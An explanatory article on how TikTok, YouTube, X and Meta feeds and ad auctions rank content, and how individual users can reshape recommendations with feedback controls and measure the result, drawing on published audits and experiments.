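# How individual users resist and redirect engagement-optimizing feeds and ads

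## How feeds and ad systems learn from a user

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how that user will respond. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of TikTok, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and X, and related software chooses the ads that appear between posts. The companies behind these feeds earn much of their money from advertising, so they have reason to increase engagement, which is measured by watch time, clicks, likes, comments and return visits. When people use a feed more, the company can show them more ads and collect more data for choosing those ads.

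Many people would not choose the feed they get. They can use the platform's controls, deliberately change their behaviour to steer the recommendations, hide their real interests with misleading clicks, alter the ads they see, replace the platform's ranking with their own, or spend less time on the feed. The effect of each method depends on which behaviour the system records and how it uses that record to choose the next item.

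### One video's path to the screen

Suppose the system has to choose which of two videos to show next in a user's feed. Video A is a compilation of car crashes, and Video B is a short video about sharpening kitchen knives from an account the user does not follow.

The platform holds far too many videos to run its most expensive model on each, so it first picks candidates. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system gathers reels from accounts the user follows, along with reels and accounts similar to those the user has recently interacted with. A lightweight model then cuts the pool to somewhere between 10 and 100. X, formerly Twitter, gave more detail when it updated its public code in May 2026. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second network turns every post into a list of the same length, and the system retrieves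 the posts whose numbers best match the user's. (It multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products.)

Other people's behaviour also affects which videos reach the pool. In an example from TikTok's introduction to its recommender, a user who has engaged with two videos may get a third because somebody else engaged with all three. The knife video might reach the pool because the user watched a cooking clip last night, or because strangers with similar histories watched the knife video.

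X also removes some posts before scoring the rest, including those from accounts the user has blocked or muted and those containing the user's muted keywords.

For each remaining candidate, a larger model estimates how the user would respond. On Facebook Reels, it predicts how long the user will watch, whether they will finish, like or hide the reel, and whether they will ask to see fewer like it. Meta's *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* adds the chance that the user will watch for less than three seconds. X lists fifteen predictions, including likes, replies, "not interested", blocks, mutes and reports.

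The system then has to boil these predictions down to one number per item. X publishes the form of the calculation:

Final score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

The platform chooses the weights. In an invented example, it gives 1 point for each second of expected watch time and 50 points for a like, and later adds a penalty of 100 points for a press of "Not interested". Real systems use the same form of arithmetic.

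| | Video A (crashes) | Video B (knives) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected watch time | 40 seconds = 40 points | 25 seconds = 25 points |
| Chance of a like | 2% × 50 = 1 | 10% × 50 = 5 |
| Score without the penalty | 41 | 30 |
| Chance of "Not interested" | 15% × 100 = 15 off | 1% × 100 = 1 off |
| Score with the penalty | 26 | 29 |

The penalty alone moves the knife video above the crash video, which would otherwise rank first by a wide margin. A button's effect depends on how heavily the platform weights it. With a penalty of 50, the crash video would still have led by 33.5 to 29.5, and the order flips only once the penalty passes about 79.

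Pressing "Not interested" affects a video's score indirectly, by changing the model's estimate of how likely the user is to press it. Even at a penalty of 100, Video A keeps its place until that estimate rises above 12%, and one press may not raise it that far.

Real weights have sometimes penalized unwanted posts much more heavily. Twitter published its formula in 2023. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of −74 for a predicted negative reaction and −369 for a predicted report, while *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply. At those values, a 2% chance of negative feedback subtracted 1.48 points, about twice what a 20% chance of a like and a 5% chance of a reply added together. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that users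 could therefore improve their feeds by spending a little time on negative feedback. He also warned that platforms change their weights often, and Twitter had already changed its own once since the release.

Those numbers are now out of date. When X published new code in January 2026, it left out the weights "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). Meta and TikTok list many of their predictions in public documentation, but without numerical weights. Users can therefore usually learn that a button counts, but seldom how much.

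Feeds also adjust the order after scoring items. TikTok replaces top-ranked videos that are too similar to those next to them, such as videos that use the same sound, and X lowers the scores of posts from an author who appears repeatedly. Once a video appears, the system logs how many seconds the user watches and whether they like it, visit the author's profile or swipe to the next item.

That log affects the feed at two speeds. X fetches the user's recent history each time it builds the feed, so last night's viewing can change today's predictions while the model stays the same. Retraining is slower and changes how the model interprets any history, but it draws on so many people's logs that one person's clicks barely affect it. An individual who wants a different feed is therefore relying almost entirely on changes to the model's input, their own recorded history.

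### Implicit and explicit signals

An implicit signal is behaviour the system records without the user telling it anything, such as watching to the end or skipping. An explicit signal is one the user sends deliberately, such as a like or a press of "Not interested". Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all use both, according to their current documentation.

| Feed | Behaviour the system reads or predicts | Deliberate messages |
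|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels (Meta) | Reels watched, how recently, and by which authors | Likes, hiding a reel, asking to see less |
| Instagram Reels (Meta) | Authors the user leaves within three seconds, profiles clicked | Saves, "Interested" and "Not interested" |
| TikTok | Videos watched, finished or skipped | Likes, follows, "Not interested", keyword filters |
| YouTube | Watch history, search history | Likes, dislikes, subscriptions, "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel", survey answers |
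| X | Pausing on a post, opening a photo, clicking, viewing a video | Likes, follows, "not interested", mute, block, report |

Comments and shares don't fit neatly into one column, because the user is addressing other people but the recommender still uses them as signals. X's list has a single entry for all replies, including angry ones.

Implicit signals far outnumber explicit ones because every video a person sees produces an implicit signal, and most people rarely use the feedback buttons. Implicit signals can also count heavily. TikTok (2023) gives finishing a longer video as an example of a strong indicator of interest, and the viewer and creator being in the same country as a weak one. New TikTok users may pick categories such as pets or travel. Those who do not pick get a generalized feed of popular videos, which TikTok begins to personalize using their first likes, comments and replays.

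Feedback buttons can be hard to find. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) point out in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok puts "Not Interested" behind the share menu or a long press on the video, where some users may never see it.

X seems to have moved towards implicit signals. Narayanan noted that the 2023 formula apparently ignored whether a user would pause over a tweet while scrolling. He approved, because rewarding pauses amplifies material that people cannot help staring at. The list X published in 2026 includes a prediction for such pauses.

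### Why engagement can misreport what a person wants

People often watch what they want to watch, but they also have inconsistent preferences, meaning that they tend to spend time on items they would not choose on reflection. A recommender that learns from watch time treats both kinds of viewing as evidence of what they want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes how users who linger on content of little long-term value inadvertently signal that they want more of it.

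*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. The same inference might have been right for a bowl of salad, but the host cannot tell from an empty bowl alone whether the guest wants more.

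Kleinberg and colleagues build a formal model in which a platform tries only to improve the user's welfare but still makes the user worse off, because it assumes that users' behaviour shows what they prefer. Replacing a greedy company with a well-meaning one would therefore not solve the problem if the new company interpreted watch time in the same way.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter users wanted the tweets that its engagement-based feed chose for them. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the feed would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts each user followed. They then asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Users wanted the engagement feed's tweets 0.06 standard deviations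 more than the recent ones, which is almost no difference, and wanted its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. The platform has since rebuilt its ranking, so the exact figures will not carry over to X today.

Meta has reported a similar problem with its own signals. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes surveys, shown in the middle of the feed, that asked viewers how well a video matched their interests. Meta's earlier rules for guessing interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that fewer than half of the videos they counted as matches were matches according to viewers. A model trained on the survey answers reached 63.2%, and Meta now uses its output in the ranking score. In a test with more than 10 million users, total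 engagement rose by 5.2%, so asking people what they like apparently can be good for business. But the survey covers only interest, and someone can be interested in videos of car crashes and still regret spending half an hour watching them.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia interviewed 20 Americans of about college age who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The researchers selected participants for this gap, so the study doesn't show how common it is. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary user, the participants made one that had more reliable sources than an engagement-maximizing feed and that they found more satisfying. This may be partly because choosing for somebody else is easier than resisting the next video oneself.

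Stated preferences are not necessarily wiser. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the tweets by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but largely because it dropped tweets from the other political side. People may, on reflection, want to hear less from their opponents.

### How an ad system differs

Separate systems put ads in the feed. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* notes that the recommender it describes does not power ads, and X's code has its own component for placing ads among the posts. Much of the prediction works the same way, but an advertiser pays for the placement and has a say in who sees the ad.

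The ad company keeps an interest profile for each account or device. The profile includes what the person has stated, such as their age, and what the company has inferred from their behaviour, such as an interest in camping or a recent move. Some of these inferences have readable labels that a user can inspect, while others exist only as numbers inside a model.

The advertiser then chooses whom to target. A tent maker might ask for adults in one region who are interested in camping, or for people who visited its website last week. It might upload its customers' email addresses for the platform to match to accounts, then ask for other people who resemble those customers. It can also leave the audience broad and let the platform use its model to look for likely buyers.

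When a place for an ad opens, the eligible ads compete in an auction that takes a fraction of a second. In a common design, the platform multiplies each bid by the predicted chance that this user will do what the advertiser is paying for. Suppose a shoe shop bids $2 a click and the model predicts a 1% chance that the user will click. The ad is then worth 2 cents to the platform. A tent maker bids only 80 cents, but its ad has a 4% chance of a click, so it is worth 3.2 cents and wins. Platforms usually also adjust the result for quality, for example when many people hide an ad. The user's past behaviour therefore affects both which advertisers can bid and which one wins.

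A feed learns mainly from what people do inside the app, while an ad system also collects data elsewhere. For example, a shop adds the ad company's code to its pages. When someone looks at a tent, the code reports the visit with an identifier, such as a browser cookie or the email address typed at checkout, which the ad company matches to an account. In its cookie notice, Meta refers to collecting information "on and off Facebook" to tailor and measure ads. Phone apps can use the device's advertising identifier. Kaplan and colleagues reset that identifier before each of their TikTok experiments so that data the app had stored under it could not carry over to the new test accounts.

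Someone who carefully ignores every tent ad on Instagram may go on seeing them because of an afternoon spent on a camping shop's website.

### Where a user can intervene

Users can influence the system most directly through the signals they already produce. Skipping a video after a second or pressing "Not interested" changes what the system logs. Whether it also changes the next video's score depends on the model's estimate and the weight given to that estimate.

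The system then infers a profile from the log. YouTube's homepage relies mainly on watch history, which a user can delete and switch off. If the history is off and there is little earlier viewing to draw on, the homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommended videos. The log may extend beyond YouTube, since according to YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results*, activity elsewhere in a person's Google account can also influence the recommendations.

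Users can sometimes change the ranking itself. Instagram lets them view reels from followed accounts in order from newest to oldest instead of by weighted score, and separate software can reorder or filter items after the platform has chosen them.

A user can also spend less time in the app. Someone who opens it for ten minutes instead of an hour doesn't change any of the weights, but sees roughly a sixth as many videos and ads.

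## Setting a goal and measuring the result

Whether pressing "Not interested" on car-crash videos for two weeks has worked depends on the user's goal. The feed may show fewer crashes but still take up two hours of the evening, or the user may cut that to one hour while the recommendations stay the same.

It is best to choose an aim, and a way to measure it, before changing anything.

| Aim | What to record before and after |
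|---|---|
| Less of a topic | Share of 200 feed items on that topic |
| More of another topic | Share of 200 feed items on the wanted topic |
| A less accurate ad profile | Share of the interests listed in the ad settings that are true |
| Less time spent | Minutes a day on all feeds, from the phone's screen-time log |
| Fewer regretted sessions | Share of sessions that the user, asked straight afterwards, would rather have skipped |

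Measurements of screen time should cover every feed, because an hour cut from TikTok can move to YouTube. Ad settings show only part of a user's profile, so a list of interests full of mistakes does not prove that the ads are badly targeted. As a second check, users can count how many of the next 50 ads match a real interest.

The aims can also conflict. Meta's survey-trained ranking increased engagement, so a feed that suits someone better may well take more of their time.

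### A self-audit

A user who wants to see fewer car crash videos starts by writing down what counts as one, including whether a near miss does, and keeps to that rule throughout. A rule that misses some videos does little harm if it misses the same kind each time. Kaplan and colleagues had ChatGPT sort the videos in their TikTok experiments, and it missed about a fifth of those that human raters classed as cooking. This lowered the cooking counts for every account, so the accounts could still be compared.

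The user then logs 200 feed items over several days, leaving out ads and livestreams. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025), Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues found that about one in four videos on TikTok's website in early 2025 was an ad and about one in twenty was a livestream.

Counting also affects the feed, because watching and skipping are signals too. Kaplan and colleagues avoided this in one test by requesting the next 200 videos from TikTok's servers without reporting any viewing. An ordinary user can't do that, but can scroll at the same pace and react in the same way during both counts.

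After the first count, the user makes one change, keeps it up for a week or two, and logs another 200 items. Say that crash videos fall from 60 to 36. A two-proportion test shows how surprising that gap would be if the true share had not moved:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares before and after (0.30 and 0.18), n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of items (200 each), and p is the share in both logs together (96 out of 400, or 0.24). The denominator is about 0.043, so z is 0.12 / 0.043, or about 2.8. Chance alone would put z above 2.58 or below −2.58 about once in 100 tries, so the fall is significant at the 1% level, the threshold Kaplan and colleagues used.

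The result passes only narrowly, since a fall to 38 would have just missed. With only 50 items in each log, the same percentages (15 crash videos, then 9) would give a z of 1.4, which chance could easily produce. Even with 200 items, the 99% range for the true fall runs from about 1 percentage point to 23, so the test gives better evidence that something changed than of how much it changed.

The test also assumes that each item is independent of the others, but watching one crash video may bring three more the same night. The real uncertainty is therefore larger than the formula gives, which is one reason to spread each count over several days.

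Eliminating a topic from a feed entirely is usually the wrong goal. Kaplan and colleagues ran accounts that skipped every video, and 8.5% of the videos those accounts received were still about cooking, 1.5% about fitness, and 1.5% about sports betting.

### Why a real change can still mislead

A z of 2.8 is decent evidence that the feed changed, but not that the user changed it, because topics can fade on their own. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran automated accounts that watched in full, liked and bookmarked videos matching their assigned interests. For vaccines and climate change, the feed still shifted strongly towards neutral videos. Someone pressing "Not interested" on vaccine videos at the time might have attributed the shift to the button.

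Mosnar and colleagues saw a similar drift in comparison accounts that watched every video the same way. TikTok tends to show less popular videos as it learns a person's tastes, so researchers sometimes use falling view counts as a sign of personalization. In these accounts, average view counts still fell by 18% to 66%. People also tend to start an audit when the feed is unusually bad, and a more ordinary week usually follows.

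The supply of videos changes too. Election posts dry up after the election, whatever anyone pressed beforehand.

A user who changes several habits at once also can't tell from the count which change helped. Someone fed up with crash videos may press "Not interested", follow three cooking channels, delete their watch history and stop scrolling in bed, all in the same weekend.

Making one change at a time solves that last problem. For the others, it helps to log a second topic that the user leaves alone, such as football. If crash videos fall by 40% and football falls by 35%, the change probably came from somewhere else. (Football should, if anything, rise slightly as crash videos make room for it.)

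Users can also test some changes by experimenting on themselves. For example, a user can toss a coin each morning to decide whether to switch on a browser extension that hides certain posts, then after a month compare the days with it on to the days with it off. This works badly for the "Not interested" button, because Monday's presses stay in the user's history and can still affect Tuesday's feed.

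### How researchers make a fairer comparison

A self-audit lacks a second copy of the user who did everything the same except for the one change. Researchers have several substitutes.

| Design | What it compares | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized experiment with volunteers | Groups of real people who get different treatments by chance | Volunteers may differ from other users |
| Sock puppets | Automated accounts with controlled behaviour | Simulated users are simpler than real ones |
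| Cloned accounts | Automated accounts with identical histories that then behave differently | Same, and much harder to build |
| Donated data | Records of what real users saw and did | No record of what they would have seen otherwise |
| Surveys | What people say they want, regret or feel | Feelings may not match what the feed did |

*Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) reports a randomized experiment on YouTube for the non-profit Mozilla, with data from 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to each video. Depending on the volunteer's group, pressing it sent YouTube a dislike, a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the watch history. For one group, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. Videos like those people rejected might have been recommended less often over time anyway, and this group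 allowed the researchers to account for any such drop. A final group saw no extra button, so the researchers could test whether an easier button led people to give more feedback.

Random assignment matters because people who choose a setting differ from people who don't. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2022) reports four large comparisons on Twitter between randomized experiments and studies of users who had chosen a change themselves. The studies of self-selected users did poorly at reproducing the experiments' results. Forum posts recommending a trick are even weaker evidence than those studies.

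Sock puppets are automated accounts that researchers run to see how a system responds to a fixed pattern of behaviour. They avoid self-selection but are less realistic than real users' accounts. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok advertising to minors, warns that each of its accounts had only one interest, whereas real adolescents have several, and that new accounts may not show how TikTok treats established ones.

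Recent audits use language models to make the accounts behave less mechanically. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 such accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. They gave the accounts 14 personas and varied the age, gender or location that X could see while keeping each persona's behaviour the same. These details made almost no difference to the feed on average, but they changed it for particular personas, and not always in the same direction. An average from any audit may hide similar variation, so a method that does nothing on average could still help or harm a particular user.

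Kaplan and colleagues came closest to comparing an account with a copy of itself. They recorded the messages that one account's app sent to TikTok about the videos it had watched, altered them to appear to come from new accounts, and sent them again. TikTok then showed the new accounts about as many cooking videos as the original. The researchers could make one clone skip a topic and another press "Not interested", with both starting from the same viewing history. Their accounts did this far more persistently than most people would, though, and they cautioned that a statistically significant change may still fall short of what a user expects.

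### Why audit results expire

Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months trying to reproduce earlier TikTok audits, chiefly those by Boeker and Urman (2022) and Vombatkere and colleagues (2024). The published code for the 2022 audit lacked essential parts, and the link to the 2024 audit's code did not work. The papers also left out details such as how long the accounts watched videos in some tests. In some of the original set-ups, accounts spent less time on videos about their supposed interests than on other videos, which may have signaled to TikTok that they preferred the other videos.

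The team rebuilt the experiment and ran it in January and February 2025. Several of the main findings did not hold up.

| | Earlier audits | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Action with the strongest effect | Following an account | Watching |
| Effect of watching beyond 75% of a video | Little extra | Strong when accounts watched for four times its length |
| Similarity between the feeds of two accounts that behave identically | 35% | 10% |
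| Share of videos that match the account's interests | 30–50% | About 36% |

Only the last row agrees.

It would be rash to conclude that TikTok now cares less about follows. When the researchers requested the accounts' data under European privacy law, the watch histories were almost complete, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same happened with ordinary accounts that people used only through the website, while likes and follows made in the phone app appeared as expected. The experiment may therefore have compared watching with buttons that had no effect. (Users in Europe can request their own data and check whether their likes are there.)

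View counts gave no consistent sign that the feeds were adapting to the accounts' behaviour, whereas hashtags did. But the hashtag differences between the watching accounts and their comparison accounts were only about one or two percentage points, and most tests used a single pair of accounts.

Other findings go out of date because the platform and its content change. Boeker and Urman had set some of their accounts to follow a sports event held that year, and three years later TikTok was unlikely to recommend videos about it. The code of TikTok's website changed several times during the 2025 study alone. TikTok also banned five of the study's accounts towards the end and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers could not run the test.

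The recommender may change too. Fortune (2026) reported in January that TikTok's new American joint venture would retrain the recommendation algorithm on US data only. Four months after the deal, the company had released no timeline or status update for the retraining, according to a letter from Senator Markey's office. An American audit from 2025 may describe a model that TikTok no longer uses, and outsiders cannot tell when it became outdated.

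### When a useless control feels useful

People can feel more in control even when a control does nothing, so users who rely on that feeling instead of counting may misjudge the result. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) gave people a slider that was supposed to adjust the popularity of the posts in a Twitter feed. Some sliders worked, and others chose posts at random. People were more satisfied with a slider than without one, whether or not it worked, and the random one raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. When the results did not match the setting, people often blamed themselves.

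A later study by Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, including Vaccaro, found a much smaller effect. *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (2025) tested 762 American adults, who browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a slider that did nothing, a button that only swapped the first two threads, or no control at all. The largest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on the seven-point scale. Follow-up tests, in which 123 people browsed their own Twitter feeds, also found little difference.

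Some sense of control remained. In the main experiment, the estimated chance of feeling in control rose from 8% to 12% when people used the useless slider, and people who felt more in control were also more satisfied. But fewer than a third of those given a slider used it. Because they chose to use it, some of the difference may come from existing differences between them and the people who didn't.

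Hsu and colleagues suggest that the 2018 effect was so large partly because the experiment showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider gave people a real benefit by letting them see more posts. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* also gives reason to doubt a strong general effect. In the 17 experiments it covers, with 10,825 participants, having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it actually improved their chances.

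Still, both slider experiments used a control that responded at once. "Not interested" changes a feed over an unknown period and gives the user little to check, which may leave more room for wishful thinking. People can misjudge even a control that works. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a study by Loecherbach in which users could adjust the diversity of their feeds, but the diversity they perceived was unrelated to the actual diversity.

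A control that shows its effects may avoid some of this. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three versions of a tool for building their own feeds on the social network Bluesky. How much work a version felt like depended less on the number of controls than on whether people could see what a control had done and fix it when it went wrong.

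## Using the platform's own controls

Feeds have several controls for rejecting a video, a channel or a topic. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to use.

| Control | What the user does | What the system can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | Taps the thumbs-down on an open video | The user disliked something about this video |
| "Not interested" | Opens a menu, or presses and holds, then taps | The user did not want this recommendation |
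| Channel block | Picks "Don't recommend channel" from a menu | The user wants nothing from this source |
| Deletion from history | Opens the history page, finds the video and removes it | Nothing new, but one piece of evidence disappears |
| Keyword filter | Goes to the settings and types in words | The user wants no videos with these words |
| Reset | Goes to the settings and confirms | Nothing new, but most of the earlier evidence disappears |
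| Written instruction | Describes what to show more or less of | Whatever the user managed to put into words |

When a user dislikes a video or presses "Not interested", the system has to infer how far that dislike extends. If the video shows a car crash, the system could drop that one video, the channel, all dashcam footage or everything with a car in it. Blocking a channel is a clear instruction, and the user can easily check whether the channel comes back. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, which reports the measurements from the 2022 YouTube experiment, notes that the more effective controls were also the ones users might read as specific instructions.

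Keyword filters are clear too, but they work only when the right words appear. A filter for "crash" misses a crash video captioned "wait for it". Kaplan and colleagues chose not to use hashtags to identify topics in their TikTok experiments because many videos have none and people invent new tags and euphemisms. Keyword filters have the same problem. TikTok's Smart Keyword Filters, added in 2025, also catch related words. According to Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), someone who filters out "remodeling" will also stop seeing "renovation".

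### Skipping and "Not interested" on TikTok

The most recent careful test of the buttons is the TikTok audit by Kaplan and colleagues. To train an account on a topic, they had it search for the topic, watch the first 25 results and then scroll through 200 videos in the main feed. While scrolling, it watched every video on the topic and skipped the rest within two seconds. On-topic videos made up 89 of the 200 for cooking, 89 for sports betting and 76 for fitness.

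For the first test, researchers copied a cooking account's viewing history to six new accounts, which then scrolled through another 200 videos each. Two accounts kept watching cooking videos, two skipped them, and two pressed "Not interested" on them.

| Behaviour | Cooking videos out of 400 | Share of the feed |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching | 122 | 30.5% |
| Skipped | 64 | 16% |
| Pressed "Not interested" | 19 | 4.75% |

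Skipping roughly halved the amount of cooking content in the feed, and the button cut it by 84%. Accounts that used the button then saw about as much cooking content as accounts that had never shown an interest in it, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

This took few presses. The two accounts saw 19 cooking videos between them, or about ten presses each over 200 videos. The accounts also watched each unwanted video before rejecting it, which should have counted in the video's favour, so TikTok seems to have given the button more weight than the viewing. Rejecting a video at once might work even better, but the experiment did not test that.

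The researchers then repeated the comparison five times for each of the three topics. Pressing "Not interested" beat skipping by a significant margin in ten of the fifteen runs. In the other five (two for cooking, two for fitness and one for betting), skipping did about as well. Users can't know in advance which result they will get, so it makes sense to use the button.

### When the topic comes back

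A relapse is the return of an unwanted topic to a feed after the user stops rejecting it and starts watching it again. To test for this, Kaplan and colleagues paired accounts that had the same history and had rejected a topic in the same way. For another 200 videos, one account in each pair kept rejecting the topic while the other started watching it again. They counted a relapse if the second account then received significantly more videos on the topic than the first.

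| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| All runs | 11 of 15 | 5 of 15 |

The button appears to give more lasting protection, but fifteen runs is a small sample. If the two methods were equally good, a gap this large would still occur about once in 15 tries. The difference for sports betting alone depends on a single run.

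One likely reason for the gap is that accounts see few videos on the topic after pressing "Not interested", so they have few chances to start watching them again. The researchers limited each phase to 200 videos partly because they worried that too much negative feedback would leave no videos on the topic for the accounts to relapse on.

A feed that returns to a topic the user had turned away from isn't necessarily at fault. If someone loses interest in cooking videos in March and wants them back in June, the feed should respond. But the system can't distinguish that person from someone who is trying to stay away from gambling and gives in one evening, for whom a quick response to new viewing is a problem.

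YouTube users have made similar complaints. One told Mozilla that "eventually it always comes back", according to The Independent. But in Mozilla's data, the effect of feedback did not change significantly between the first week and more than four weeks later. A topic may return because the user has watched it again, perhaps without noticing, rather than because the feedback has worn off.

Unlike real users, the TikTok accounts never took up a new interest while rejecting the old one, which could make the controls look less effective than they are. A person who rejects crash videos and starts watching knife-sharpening videos gives the system something else to show, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge.

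### Two experiments on YouTube

Ricks and McCrosky drew much more pessimistic conclusions from their 2022 YouTube experiment. In it, a "Stop Recommending" button sent one of four kinds of feedback or, for the placebo group, nothing.

The researchers paired each rejected video with every video YouTube recommended afterwards. Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs, and a model trained on their judgments estimated the rest. Mozilla called a pair a bad recommendation if the two videos were too similar. The model estimated that about 2.3% of pairs in the placebo group were bad recommendations.

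Compared with the placebo, the four kinds of feedback prevented the following shares of bad recommendations:

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

Even blocking a channel did not always stop YouTube from recommending it. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the placebo group and 0.1% in the group that blocked it. Blocking therefore cut these recommendations by roughly three quarters, whereas users would expect it to eliminate them. Some volunteers may have found the channel again through search and watched it, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

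YouTube objected to how Mozilla framed the question. According to Android Central's *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, spokesperson Elena Hernandez said that viewers can block a video or a channel, but that the controls do not filter out whole topics or viewpoints because this could create echo chambers. YouTube also complained that Mozilla's report ignored how YouTube's systems work, according to Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*.

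The reply is partly convincing, because if "Not interested" applies only to one video, a similar video the next day does not show that the button failed. But this limit cannot explain why blocked channels reappeared. Echo chambers are a reasonable worry when someone rejects political opponents, but it is hard to see what a person loses by avoiding videos of car crashes.

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), a University of Michigan study, suggests that the button can affect a whole topic. The researchers ran 140 sock puppet accounts in August 2022, of which 139 finished. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right. It then repeated one strategy 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The researchers recorded the top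 ten homepage recommendations and the top ten beside a video before the viewing, after it, and after the removal attempts.

The topics took up between 2% and 11% of the homepage before the viewing and between 20% and 37% afterwards. The table shows how much each strategy then changed a topic's share, averaged over the four topics.

| Strategy, repeated 40 times | Homepage | Beside a video |
|---|---|---|
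| "Not interested" on a recommended video | −88% | −9% |
| Delete watched videos from the history | −77% | −20% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | −49% | −2% |
| Dislike watched videos | −45% | +24% |
| Watch politically neutral news | −38% | −1% |
| Dislike recommended videos | −30% | −17% |
| Only refresh the page | +32% | −2% |

Only "Not interested" and the channel block significantly reduced the share of homepage videos on all four topics. No strategy had a significant effect on the recommendations beside videos. The size of the reduction also varied by topic. "Not interested" cut antitheist videos from 42% of the homepage to 2%, but cut videos from the political left only from 28% to 10%. Each percentage is based on only 50 recommendations, so 2% is a single video.

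Liu and colleagues also checked which channels the remaining videos came from. After 40 rounds of "Not interested", none came from channels where the accounts had pressed the button, and few came from other channels on the topic. After 40 rounds of channel blocks, almost no videos came from the blocked channels, but unblocked channels on the topic still supplied 16% to 24% of the homepage. Blocking works well against a single channel but much less well against a topic that hundreds of channels cover.

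### How 11% and 88% can both be right

The two YouTube experiments took place within months of each other, so a change in the recommender probably doesn't explain the gap. The main difference was in how people and sock puppets behaved. A sock puppet pressed "Not interested" whenever its one topic appeared on the homepage and stopped watching videos on that topic. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever bothered them, perhaps only once, and otherwise used YouTube as usual. Some probably kept watching videos similar to those they had rejected. Liu and colleagues add that volunteers could also use YouTube's own buttons, so people in the placebo group may have sent real feedback, which would have made every control look weaker.

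The studies also measured change differently. The Michigan researchers looked at the homepage after the last of 40 rounds, while Mozilla counted recommendations from the first button press onwards. If a topic falls steadily from 30% of the feed to 3%, checking only at the end shows a 90% drop. Averaging over the whole period gives a share of 16.5%, a drop of 45%.

Where the recommendations appeared could explain only part of the gap. Mozilla included both the homepage and the sidebar beside videos, and it too found that feedback had less effect in the sidebar. But if half of the recommendations came from each place, the Michigan figures of 88% and 9% would still average nearly 50%, far above Mozilla's 11%.

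The experiments also disagree about which control is best. Mozilla found the channel block most effective, even when counting only similar videos from other channels. The Michigan study, which used sock puppets, found "Not interested" much more effective than the other controls. In its accompanying survey, however, people who had used the controls agreed more with Mozilla. They rated the effectiveness of the channel block at 4.1 out of 5, deletion from history at 3.8, "Not interested" at 3.4 and the dislike button at 2.5. Their ratings may be accurate for their own feeds, since they use the buttons more like Mozilla's volunteers than like a sock puppet.

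A user who wants to remove one clear topic from the homepage can reasonably hope for something closer to the Michigan result if they press "Not interested" every time it appears, but should expect something closer to Mozilla's if they press it only now and then. In either case, they should not expect much change in the recommendations beside a video. Liu and colleagues suggest that these depend mainly on the video that is playing, so a user who opens one crash video will probably see more of them next to it, whatever they pressed beforehand.

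### Most people do not give much feedback

Many people cannot use the best button because they don't know it exists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of the country's YouTube users. About 44% did not know about "Not interested", and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Nearly everyone knew about the dislike button, which did poorly in both experiments.

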